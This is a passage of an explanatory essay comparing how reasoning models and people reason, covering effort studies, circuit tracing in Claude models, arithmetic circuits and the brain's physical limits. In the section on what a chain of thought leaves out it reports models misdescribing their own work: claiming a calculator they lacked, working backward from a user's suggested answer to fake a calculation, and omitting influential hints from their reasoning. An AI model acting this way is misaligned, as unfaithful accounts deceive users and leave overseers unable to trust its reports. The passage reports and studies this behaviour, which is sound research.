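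It reveals even less about reasoning. Most participants were following a story or reading simple sentences rather than solving problems, and the brain's language network doesn't handle most of the abilities that reasoning models have gained. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with other brain networks as the models acquire knowledge and learn to reason. Doing that well would require recordings of people solving hard problems and models working on the same ones.

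## Whether models and people find the same problems hard

Behaviour is easier to compare than brain activity. Researchers can give a person and a model the same puzzle and check how much effort each puts in and whether each gets it right. By the rule adopted earlier, the two use different algorithms if they get different problems wrong, or if their effort grows differently as problems get harder.

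### Seconds and tokens

In November 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They tested people and models on seven kinds of problem: sums in numerals, sums in words, syllogisms, other formal logic, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. They timed people to the millisecond. For models they counted the tokens in the chain of thought, because a model's time in seconds depends more on the hardware than on how much the model reasons, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

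The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Within each kind of problem, R1 tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, put the average correlation at 0.57. When the averages for the seven kinds of problem were compared, the correlation was 0.97. People took the least time and R1 wrote the least on arithmetic, and both measures were highest on ARC. Five other open models gave similar results.

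The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, and it could be high just because some kinds of problem involve more work than others. An ARC puzzle has several grids to study and another to fill in, so it takes longer than a sum whatever method the solver uses. The correlations within one kind of problem are more informative, and they are lower. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data for the ARC puzzles and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model used as a control, had a correlation of −0.05.

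### Allowing for the length of the question

People take longer to read a long question, and a model may write more about it because there is more to restate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for question length in a test with 120 people and 160 problems. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. The options are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the expected answer is the phone.

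Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Arthur chose it because the form of the stories doesn't reveal how hard each problem is. By contrast, the syllogism "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C" looks easy, while "Some A are not B; all C are B; so some A are not C" looks hard. A model could learn to write more whenever it sees the second form, without doing any more searching.

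The length of a problem correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. If length also correlated at, say, 0.5 with token counts, length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between tokens and times (0.67 × 0.5). Arthur therefore predicted both times and tokens from length, subtracted the predictions from the actual values and correlated what was left, which is called a partial correlation.

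The partial correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, which Arthur told to think step by step, scored 0.20, and the gap between it and R1 could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Every reasoning model scored higher than V3, but with only one ordinary model in the comparison, it's hard to say how much of the match with people depends on training a model to reason at length.

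A single run of a model is noisy, like one person's response time. When Arthur ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 25 times with some randomness and averaged the token counts, its partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. In single runs, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in human times that wasn't noise. That is a lot for two such different systems, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

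### Decisions with no right answer

Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from the results. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, but when both contain the same slur, people have to weigh other details, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31 percent longer on same-slur pairs than on other pairs, and six reasoning models wrote 51 to 306 percent more tokens. Because Davidson controlled which slurs appeared, this is evidence that the difficulty itself caused both increases.

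For single decisions, the correlation between the time a person took and the number of tokens a model used was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over the 28 possible combinations of slurs, it rose to 0.85 to 0.93. One person's time on one pair depends heavily on reading speed and distractions, and averaging about a thousand decisions removes most of that variation. Grouping the pairs at random didn't raise the correlation, so averaging alone doesn't explain the match. The kinds of decision that are hard for people are therefore largely the same ones that are hard for models, but the match is much weaker for individual decisions. De Varda's two figures follow the same pattern.

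The percentages also show how effort grows with problem size, which the correlations don't. Arthur, Davidson, and Hu and Wang all correlate the logarithms of times and tokens. Suppose a person's time grows in proportion to the size of a problem, n, while a model's tokens grow in proportion to n². Since log n² = 2 log n, the correlation between the logarithms would be exactly 1. Yet on a problem ten times as large, the person would need ten times as long and the model a hundred times as many tokens. These correlations therefore can't show whether effort grows in the same way for both, which would help tell two algorithms apart.

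### A bird and a car

Marin Dujmović objected in a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the original paper. As Hu and Wang summarise it, the letter compares people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, so their behaviour can be correlated without any shared mechanism. Similarly, adding three numbers takes more operations than adding two, so nearly any system that works in steps will take longer to do it. The match may come from the problems themselves and have little to do with how people or models solve them.

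De Varda and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim a shared mechanism, and that the match was a regularity worth explaining. Hu and Wang, and Davidson, take the same position. The claim is then about what Marr called the computational level, where two systems can be alike because they face the same task. This is a fair defence, but without a claim about mechanism, the finding loses most of its relevance to whether transformers reason in a new way. The original presentation had also suggested a stronger claim. According to MIT News, de Varda and Fedorenko saw the match as one way in which reasoning models think like people.

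Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the tokens measure work that a problem requires. If they do, cutting them should make a model less accurate. The researchers varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the chain of thought entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as two-digit ones, although people were slower with two digits. Vankov and colleagues suspect that training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that models simply reproduce this pattern.

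That experiment is the strongest evidence against the comparison. It suggests that on most of these tasks the model could find the answer in very few passes and the rest of the text it wrote was unnecessary, while people presumably needed the time they took. But the tasks were fairly easy for such a model. In Kurtulush's experiment, described earlier, chain of thought raised scores on mathematics problems by more than 50 percentage points, so the result doesn't apply to problems that need many steps.

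### A habit from training

GPT-OSS models can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang reasoned that if the match with people came from how much computation a model does while answering, changing the setting should strengthen or weaken that match. They tested two models on six tasks. Across tasks, the correlation with human times was 0.89 at all three settings, and the correlations within tasks barely changed.

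This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the effort setting had little effect on how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, chains of thought were almost equally long at low and high effort. The experiment therefore can't show much about the effect of writing more, and Hu and Wang's statistical tests were inconclusive. They conclude that the setting is an upper limit, which models seldom reach, and that training has already fixed how much a model writes on each kind of problem. They compare this to a skilled person whose routine doesn't change much when there is more time.

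Earlier work by Hu and colleagues supports this reading better. They trained smaller models on the chains of thought of larger models, which had learned by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The larger models' average correlation with human times was 0.64. The smaller models still wrote long chains, but their correlation was 0.34. If models matched people merely because they had imitated longer solutions to harder problems, the smaller models' correlation should have been closer to that of the larger ones.

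Hu and Wang also found the match in finer detail. They compared easier and harder sums, such as those with two or three numbers and those with or without carrying, and the models wrote more on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. People are reliably slower when a sum in numerals involves carrying, but not when the sum is in words, and GPT-OSS-120B reproduced this difference. A general habit of writing more about anything that looks difficult wouldn't easily explain this pattern. Vankov's group could still accept most of this, since both sides now think that training sets the length in advance. Either way, the match comes from the learning rule. Nobody in this dispute has tested whether a recurrent network with the same training would show the same match.

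### Knowing when to stop

Models and people can find the same problems hard and still behave differently when they are stuck. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People who solved it had worked about 27 percent longer than people who failed, whereas models that failed had written about 26 percent more than models that succeeded.

Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. Models that failed kept going, and used more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually". Wang explains the difference with the rule that a solver continues as long as the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the downside of another step. Every extra minute takes effort and time from a volunteer, but an extra step has a downside for a model only if its training penalised length.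 Training may even have rewarded long answers for their own sake.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang is comparing different models with each other, and one of them got 380 of 400 puzzles wrong. The pattern on intuitive problems was similar but less certain. On relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Even if the difference is real, people and models may search in the same way but stop at different points, as a bored person and a determined one might.

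### Shared mistakes

Arthur also checked whether models and people failed on the same problems. People chose the expected explanation 82.5 percent of the time on problems that R1 got right, but only 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong. The pattern held for the other models. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were working out the answers, since a model that had memorised them would have made few errors.

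Some of this overlap may come from how the problems were built. People wrote explanations for the story fragments, other people changed them slightly to make them wrong, and software kept the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. If people do no better than chance on a problem, its official answer may be doubtful, and a person and a model would then both be marked wrong for the same sensible answer.

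Other work finds both similarities and differences. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning, and that both rely on pattern matching. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that both have the weakness of judging an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. But on the Wason task, which involves choosing cards to turn over to test a rule, large models generally did better than people and made somewhat different mistakes. The conditions weren't quite equal, because people clicked on cards one at a time while models had to name both cards at once.

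Models also seem to lack some human biases about causes. If a lawn is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, but people tend to adjust their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most models did not show this bias and followed rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned.

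The differences between models' errors and people's errors suggest that the two sometimes use different algorithms. The similarities are harder to interpret because language models learn from text that people wrote, including bad arguments, and could pick up human mistakes whatever algorithm they use.

### Reasoning without language

A reasoning model works through a problem in words. Much of the evidence suggests that human reasoning doesn't depend on language, although many people feel that they reason in words too. Arthur summarises brain imaging that separates the language network from the multiple-demand network, which is active during mathematics, inductive reasoning and unfamiliar problems. Arthur also cites a 2026 study by Hope Kean and colleagues of people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. The study indicates that formal logical reasoning doesn't rely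 on natural language.

*Seeing inferences* studied people as they drew simple conclusions from wordless scenes. When they ruled out one possibility and inferred the other, their brain activity closely resembled activity during verbal reasoning. The study attributes the overlap to logical operations that work on both words and pictures, rather than to silent speech.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes a long-standing disagreement between those who regard language as at least part of the medium of thought and those who regard it as a channel for thoughts that already exist. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports worse reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, argues that supposedly non-verbal tests, such as arranging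 pictures into a story, can still involve language.

Some people reason well after losing most of their language, which shows that a person can reason without it. Others with aphasia reason poorly, but that doesn't show that reasoning depends on language, because a stroke can also damage neighbouring regions and the instructions may be hard to follow. Language could still make reasoning easier, and adults with aphasia learned much of what they know before they lost language.

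De Varda doubts that writing out a chain of thought makes a model's reasoning unlike a brain's. He told MIT News that models' chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation is probably abstract rather than linguistic, as in people. Other findings fit this, since they show cases where the words themselves contribute little to the reasoning. Arthur notes that on some tasks meaningless filler tokens can replace a chain of thought, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which deleting half the steps barely hurt performance.

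A chain of thought is part of the model's computation as well as a record of it. When a problem has more steps than the model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, as people do in long division. But people can also carry a half-finished thought forward silently, through the loops in their brains. A standard transformer can't do that to the same extent because of its architecture.

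## What the circuits inside language models reveal about how they reason

The same problems can be hard for two systems, and their internal activity can even be similar, while they use different algorithms. With a language model, researchers can look for the algorithm directly, because they can read every number the model computes and change any of them to see what happens. This research provides the most direct evidence on whether models reason the way people do, although it examines only the models.

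### Two early circuits

A circuit is a set of a network's parts that together carry out one computation. One of the first circuits researchers understood in language models copies patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose the unusual name "Zelda Okafor" appears early in a text, and each half is one token. When "Zelda" appears again, two attention heads in different layers let the model predict "Okafor". The first head has already stored a record of the preceding token at each position, so the position of "Okafor" contains a record of "Zelda". The second, called an induction head, uses the current "Zelda" as its query, finds the position with the matching record and copies the token from that position, "Okafor", as its prediction.

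According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Catherine Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence in 2022 that induction heads are a main reason models can pick up patterns from their input. One is that the heads form at the point in training when this ability sharply improves. People also complete patterns they have met only once, but a transformer can do it across far more text, as in the example of the password before the *Odyssey*.

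The other early example looks less human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers worked out how small transformers learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The networks turned each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. These add up to 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

A network has no clock hands to turn, so it uses cosines. If A and B are the two angles, a unit can easily receive cos A + cos B as its input, the form that *Assign and Add* (2026) tests for in a small transformer. The unit then applies a nonlinear function. If that function were squaring, the result would include

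2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The first term on the right depends only on the sum, and other units can cancel the second. People who add this way presumably picture a clock rather than use trigonometry. However, these networks were tiny and were trained only on this task, so they couldn't show what a large language model does.

### How researchers trace a computation

Large models are harder to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. They seem to represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that has to reproduce their output while keeping very few of its own units active at a time. The substitute's units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise,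 such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of how the active features affect each other. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it adds 1 to the input of "Texas". The full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the less important parts, typically leaving a tenth of the features and other nodes while keeping about 80 percent of the behaviour the graph explains.

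The graph describes the substitute, which may not work the way the original does. Researchers therefore test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model, or swapping it for another, and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

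In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", but "Dallas" features also connected directly to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce.

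Anthropic researchers have since tested the same idea on many prompts in newer models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured how a small change in each layer would affect the model's chance of producing each word, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them, for each word, a direction in the layer's vectors. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

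Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked about 17 percent earlier in the stack of layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the step before it has the answer, and that the swap didn't work simply because the "spider" direction contained some of the number 8. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 also became prominent in that order through the layers.

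Most people would presumably answer the spider question in the same two steps, so the algorithm is the same at this level of description. The difference is that a model does both steps in one forward pass, while a brain can use recurrent loops.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can plan how a line of verse will end before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

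The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, Sonnet 4.5 was going to end a line with "coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" at the start of the line changed the ending to "morning light".

People who write rhyming verse often choose the rhyme first, so this is another case where the model's method looks like a human one. It also shows that a model trained to predict the next token can plan further ahead. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their technique misses some of its plans.

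### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Haiku's circuit instead has two paths that run at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

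This method needs no carrying, because the estimate already includes the carried 10. It works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry, so the same wrong answer could come from two different algorithms.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The circuit showed no sign of this method. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to do addition separately.

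Parts of this method resemble what people do. Many people have memorised the one-digit sums, and psychologists have found that people reject a wrong sum faster when it is far from the right one, which suggests that they also judge its rough size. People also misreport how they reached a decision. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give the example of choice blindness. In a well-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenters secretly gave them the other photograph, and many explained why they had picked that one. Dehaene and Naccache say that people can observe their own thinking to some extent, but mostly when it is slow and step by step.

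Both models and people can give false explanations of how they reached an answer. They differ more clearly in how they calculate. Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit to get the exact answer, while people who want an exact answer usually work through the digits in order.

### Rules of thumb or a general method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules of thumb. They examined individual units in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, as it solved problems such as 226 − 68. One unit was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others responded when one of the numbers was in a certain range. Each unit slightly raised the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and 158 got the highest score because enough units raised it.

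Only about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers were necessary, roughly 1.5 percent of the total. The researchers could match 91 percent of these units to a rule that a person could recognise. About 45 percent of the units important for each operation mattered only for that operation, so the model didn't use one procedure for all arithmetic.

Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of that model, does reuse a procedure for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, which it might have turned as the small networks did.

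To test this, the researchers took the model's internal activity while it worked out 6 + 8 and inserted it into questions about months. The model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activity from a month question into ordinary sums, it tended to answer 14. The same 28 units in one layer did the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

These units still use circles, but ones suited to decimal numbers rather than months. Each circle has a period, the number of steps before it repeats. A circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, so 4 and 14 are at the same point. A circle with a period of 100 separates them, putting 4 at 14.4 degrees and 14 at 50.4 degrees. All the periods the researchers found divide evenly into 100, so these circles can't distinguish 14 from 114. The model did sometimes answer 114 after the researchers inserted the activity for 14.

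The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A unit that is active for answers between 150 and 180 looks like a rule of thumb by itself, but could also be part of a slow wave that tracks a number's size. Haiku's two paths also compute the last digit and the rough size. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews work that found a similar division, in which feed-forward layers estimate size and attention layers handle the faster waves. In one account of errors in long sums, noise in the carry signal pushes a digit up or down by one.

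But the general method doesn't always give the right answer. Llama answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle. When it got a month question wrong, the inserted activity still showed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. The model could add, but it often failed to turn a number above 12 back into a month. Many people also count months by numbering them, but someone who knows to subtract 12 can do so as many times as needed.

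The wave patterns probably don't come from attention alone. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes them as universal in language models, but finds that whether a model represents them in an easily usable form depends on its data, architecture, training procedure and how text is split into tokens. In models trained only on addition, this depended on whether a number was one token or several.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next token, and argues that its apparent logic is only a set of statistical regularities copied from data. The description is correct, but it doesn't specify which algorithm the model uses. The swap to California shows that Haiku has a circuit that works out the state, not just a table of memorised sentences. Højer's claim that nothing in training guarantees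 logical consistency is better supported, for example by the model that computed the right sum and then named the wrong month.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought can misdescribe the computation behind it, as Haiku's account of carrying did. In one case Lindsey and colleagues studied, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the circuit showed it finding the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

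In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had already worked out the problem and got 4. The circuit worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The model then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine, which is actually about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to match. A student does the same thing when they look up the answer at the back of the book and adjust their working to fit.

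These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its chain of thought in 75 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 61 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. They also apply only to hints that can replace reasoning, not to problems a model must work through to solve.

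The written steps can help a model solve such problems. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions in Sonnet 4.5 and gave it school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how each step affected the probability of later ones in four reasoning models, and found signs that the first and last steps were especially influential. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer even if it omits one of the reasons for it.

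Training a model to reason at length may not give it many new circuits. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes evidence that ordinary language models already have much of this ability, including internal directions for backtracking, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use it. Reasoning models also make effective use of about as many layers per token as the models they came from, so they improve by writing more.

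Researchers have traced this training in detail only in very small settings. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights as they learned noughts and crosses, and looked for seven abstractions that could help them play. Where it found none of the seven, the models could still have used other abstractions or built temporary circuits while generating text.

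A model can also backtrack without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models of the kind described earlier, which reason in hidden states instead of text. On 32 percent of multiple-choice questions, one answer led for at least three steps before the model settled on another. Accuracy was 34 percent higher on these questions than on the rest. In 72 percent of the reversals, the rejected answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. People do something similar when they reject an answer that merely sounds right.

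### Setting a circuit beside a brain

Gurnee and colleagues compare the word directions to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, but a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, so a person can report it and reason with it. In one experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the passage's language and an author who wrote in that language, the model output "French" and "Victor Hugo". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Similarly, people can speak a language without being able to state its grammar.

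Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but important differences. The human workspace depends on loops in the brain. Transformers lack these loops, although they note that a transformer's layers and its writing of successive tokens may partly make up for this. The model's workspace also seems somewhat larger. It holds about six coherent ideas in total, compared with the three or four items people can usually keep in working memory.

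The two workspaces are similar in what they do, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The word directions account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity, and the basic method finds only concepts that can be expressed as a single token.

Circuit tracing is limited too. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The method reveals least about attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers, because it takes the attention weights as given. It can follow information from one position to another, but it can't explain why a head attended to a particular position.

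Nobody has traced a comparable circuit for human reasoning. Neuroscientists can't replace one thought with another in a person's brain and watch the conclusion change, which Dehaene and Naccache call a dream for their field. The evidence about people in these comparisons therefore comes from their behaviour and what they say about their own thinking. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head may say that they carried the 1, but this may not describe how they got the answer, since Haiku gave the same explanation after computing the sum a different way.

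## Which limits on brains a transformer escapes and which it keeps

Even where transformers reason much as people do, they might go further because they escape many of the brain's biological limits. Shane Legg makes this argument in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). A brain weighs a few pounds and uses about 20 watts, while a data centre can weigh several million pounds and use 200 megawatts. Neurons signal 100 to 200 times a second, and their signals travel at about 30 metres a second. A data centre's channels can carry 10 billion signals a second at the speed of light. Legg puts the gap at six to eight orders of magnitude on all four measures, and concludes that AI will go far beyond human intelligence.

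The argument is that features of biological networks cap human intelligence, and that transformers can exceed it because they lack those features. This conclusion needs another premise, that nothing else prevents transformers from exceeding human intelligence. A payroll program running in the same data centre as a transformer has the same power supply and fast signals, but it isn't intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several other things that might limit transformers, including an inability to train certain skills and limitations of the AI that starts the intelligence explosion. Legg partly supplies the missing premise by assuming that researchers will keep learning how to build intelligent systems.

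All four of Legg's measures also describe hardware, so, like the advantages Hinton describes, they aren't specific to transformers. Other limits have other sources.

| Limit | Whose limit | Does a transformer escape it? | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power supply of about 20 watts | Brains | Yes, by using far more electricity | Hardware |
| The size of the skull | Brains | Yes | Hardware |
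| Slow signals | Brains | Yes | Hardware |
| Wiring that takes up a growing share of the space | Brains | Partly, but it has to move data to and from memory | Hardware |
| A small working memory | Brains | Yes for storing text, less clearly for combining ideas | Architecture and hardware |
| One lifetime of learning | Brains | Yes in training, no during use | Hardware and scale; a new learning rule could do the rest |
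| Attention whose cost grows with the square of the text's length | Transformers | Only partly, through sparse attention | Architecture |
| A finite supply of human text | Language models | Partly, by practising on tasks with checkable results | Learning rule |
| Traffic between memory and processor | Digital chips | No | Hardware |
| Intractable problems | Any computer | No | None of the four |
| Processes with no shortcut | Any computer | No | None of the four |
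| The need for experiments | Any computer | No, though it may need fewer | None of the four |

### Power, space and distance

The brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight but uses 20 percent of the energy they burn at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including people, and found that the glucose used per neuron varied by only 40 percent. If energy use per neuron stayed the same, a human brain with twice as many neurons would need 40 watts instead of 20, or about 410 extra kilocalories a day.

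That is one more meal, which is easy to buy at a supermarket, but our ancestors had to find their food. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend eight hours a day foraging to feed their brains and large bodies. Herculano-Houzel thinks people could support 86 billion neurons only because they learned to cook, which gets more energy out of food. So the energy supply probably limited brain size during evolution. It matters less today, when people could easily eat more but can't grow extra neurons.

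A larger skull wouldn't solve the problem alone, because neurons have to communicate. In species with bigger brains, neurons are farther apart and signals take longer to travel between them. A thicker axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) is faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and makes it only about 40 percent faster. The wiring also takes up a larger share of a bigger brain. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites a comparison of 59 mammal species in which the volume of white matter, mostly long-distance wiring, grew as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23. Ten times as much grey matter therefore comes with about 17 times as much white matter.

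Evolution can't shrink axons much further either. A neuron fires when tiny protein gates in its membrane open, and heat can open one by accident. A thick axon has so many gates that one accidental opening makes little difference, but in an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, it can set off a false signal. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, doubts that they establish a hard limit on brain function. He expects diminishing returns, so "cap" is too strong a word for the first premise.

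Distance limits computers much less than it limits brains. A nerve signal travelling at 30 metres a second takes 5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so chips that far apart could in principle exchange signals as quickly as opposite sides of a brain do.

The comparison of power is less fair. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) points out that comparing a chip's hundreds of watts with the brain's tens ignores how much work each does. A data centre also serves many people at once, so Legg's figure shows how much power engineers can supply, but not how much goes into any one line of thought. If 200 megawatts supported a million conversations, each would use 200 watts, which is ten times as much as a brain rather than ten million times.

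### Memory and experience

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that adults can hold perhaps five to seven chunks of information in working memory. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that a person's senses gather about a billion bits a second, while their behaviour expresses only about 10.

Transformers have clearly escaped the brain's limit on how much information it can keep available, but they may still be limited, as brains are, in how much they can think about at once. A transformer can look up any of a million tokens in its input. This is partly because of its architecture, since a conventional recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, and partly because the hardware has room for all the keys and values. But a long input is more like a book open on a desk than like working memory,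 and Dehaene and Naccache judged the model's workspace to be only somewhat larger than a person's.

Removing a limit could also do harm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication is good for people. In his view, people have to build deep models of the world and of each other because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that exchanges data quickly may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, but they leave open whether that is enough.

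A brain has only one lifetime in which to learn. Digital networks escape this limit in training by pooling what many copies learn, but part of the limit returns during use because their weights are frozen.

### The cost of attention

Attention gives transformers a computational burden that brains don't have. Each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, so a text of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 pairs, or about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. Every head in every layer compares the tokens in each pair, so a model with 60 layers of 64 heads would make about 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons for the million-token text.

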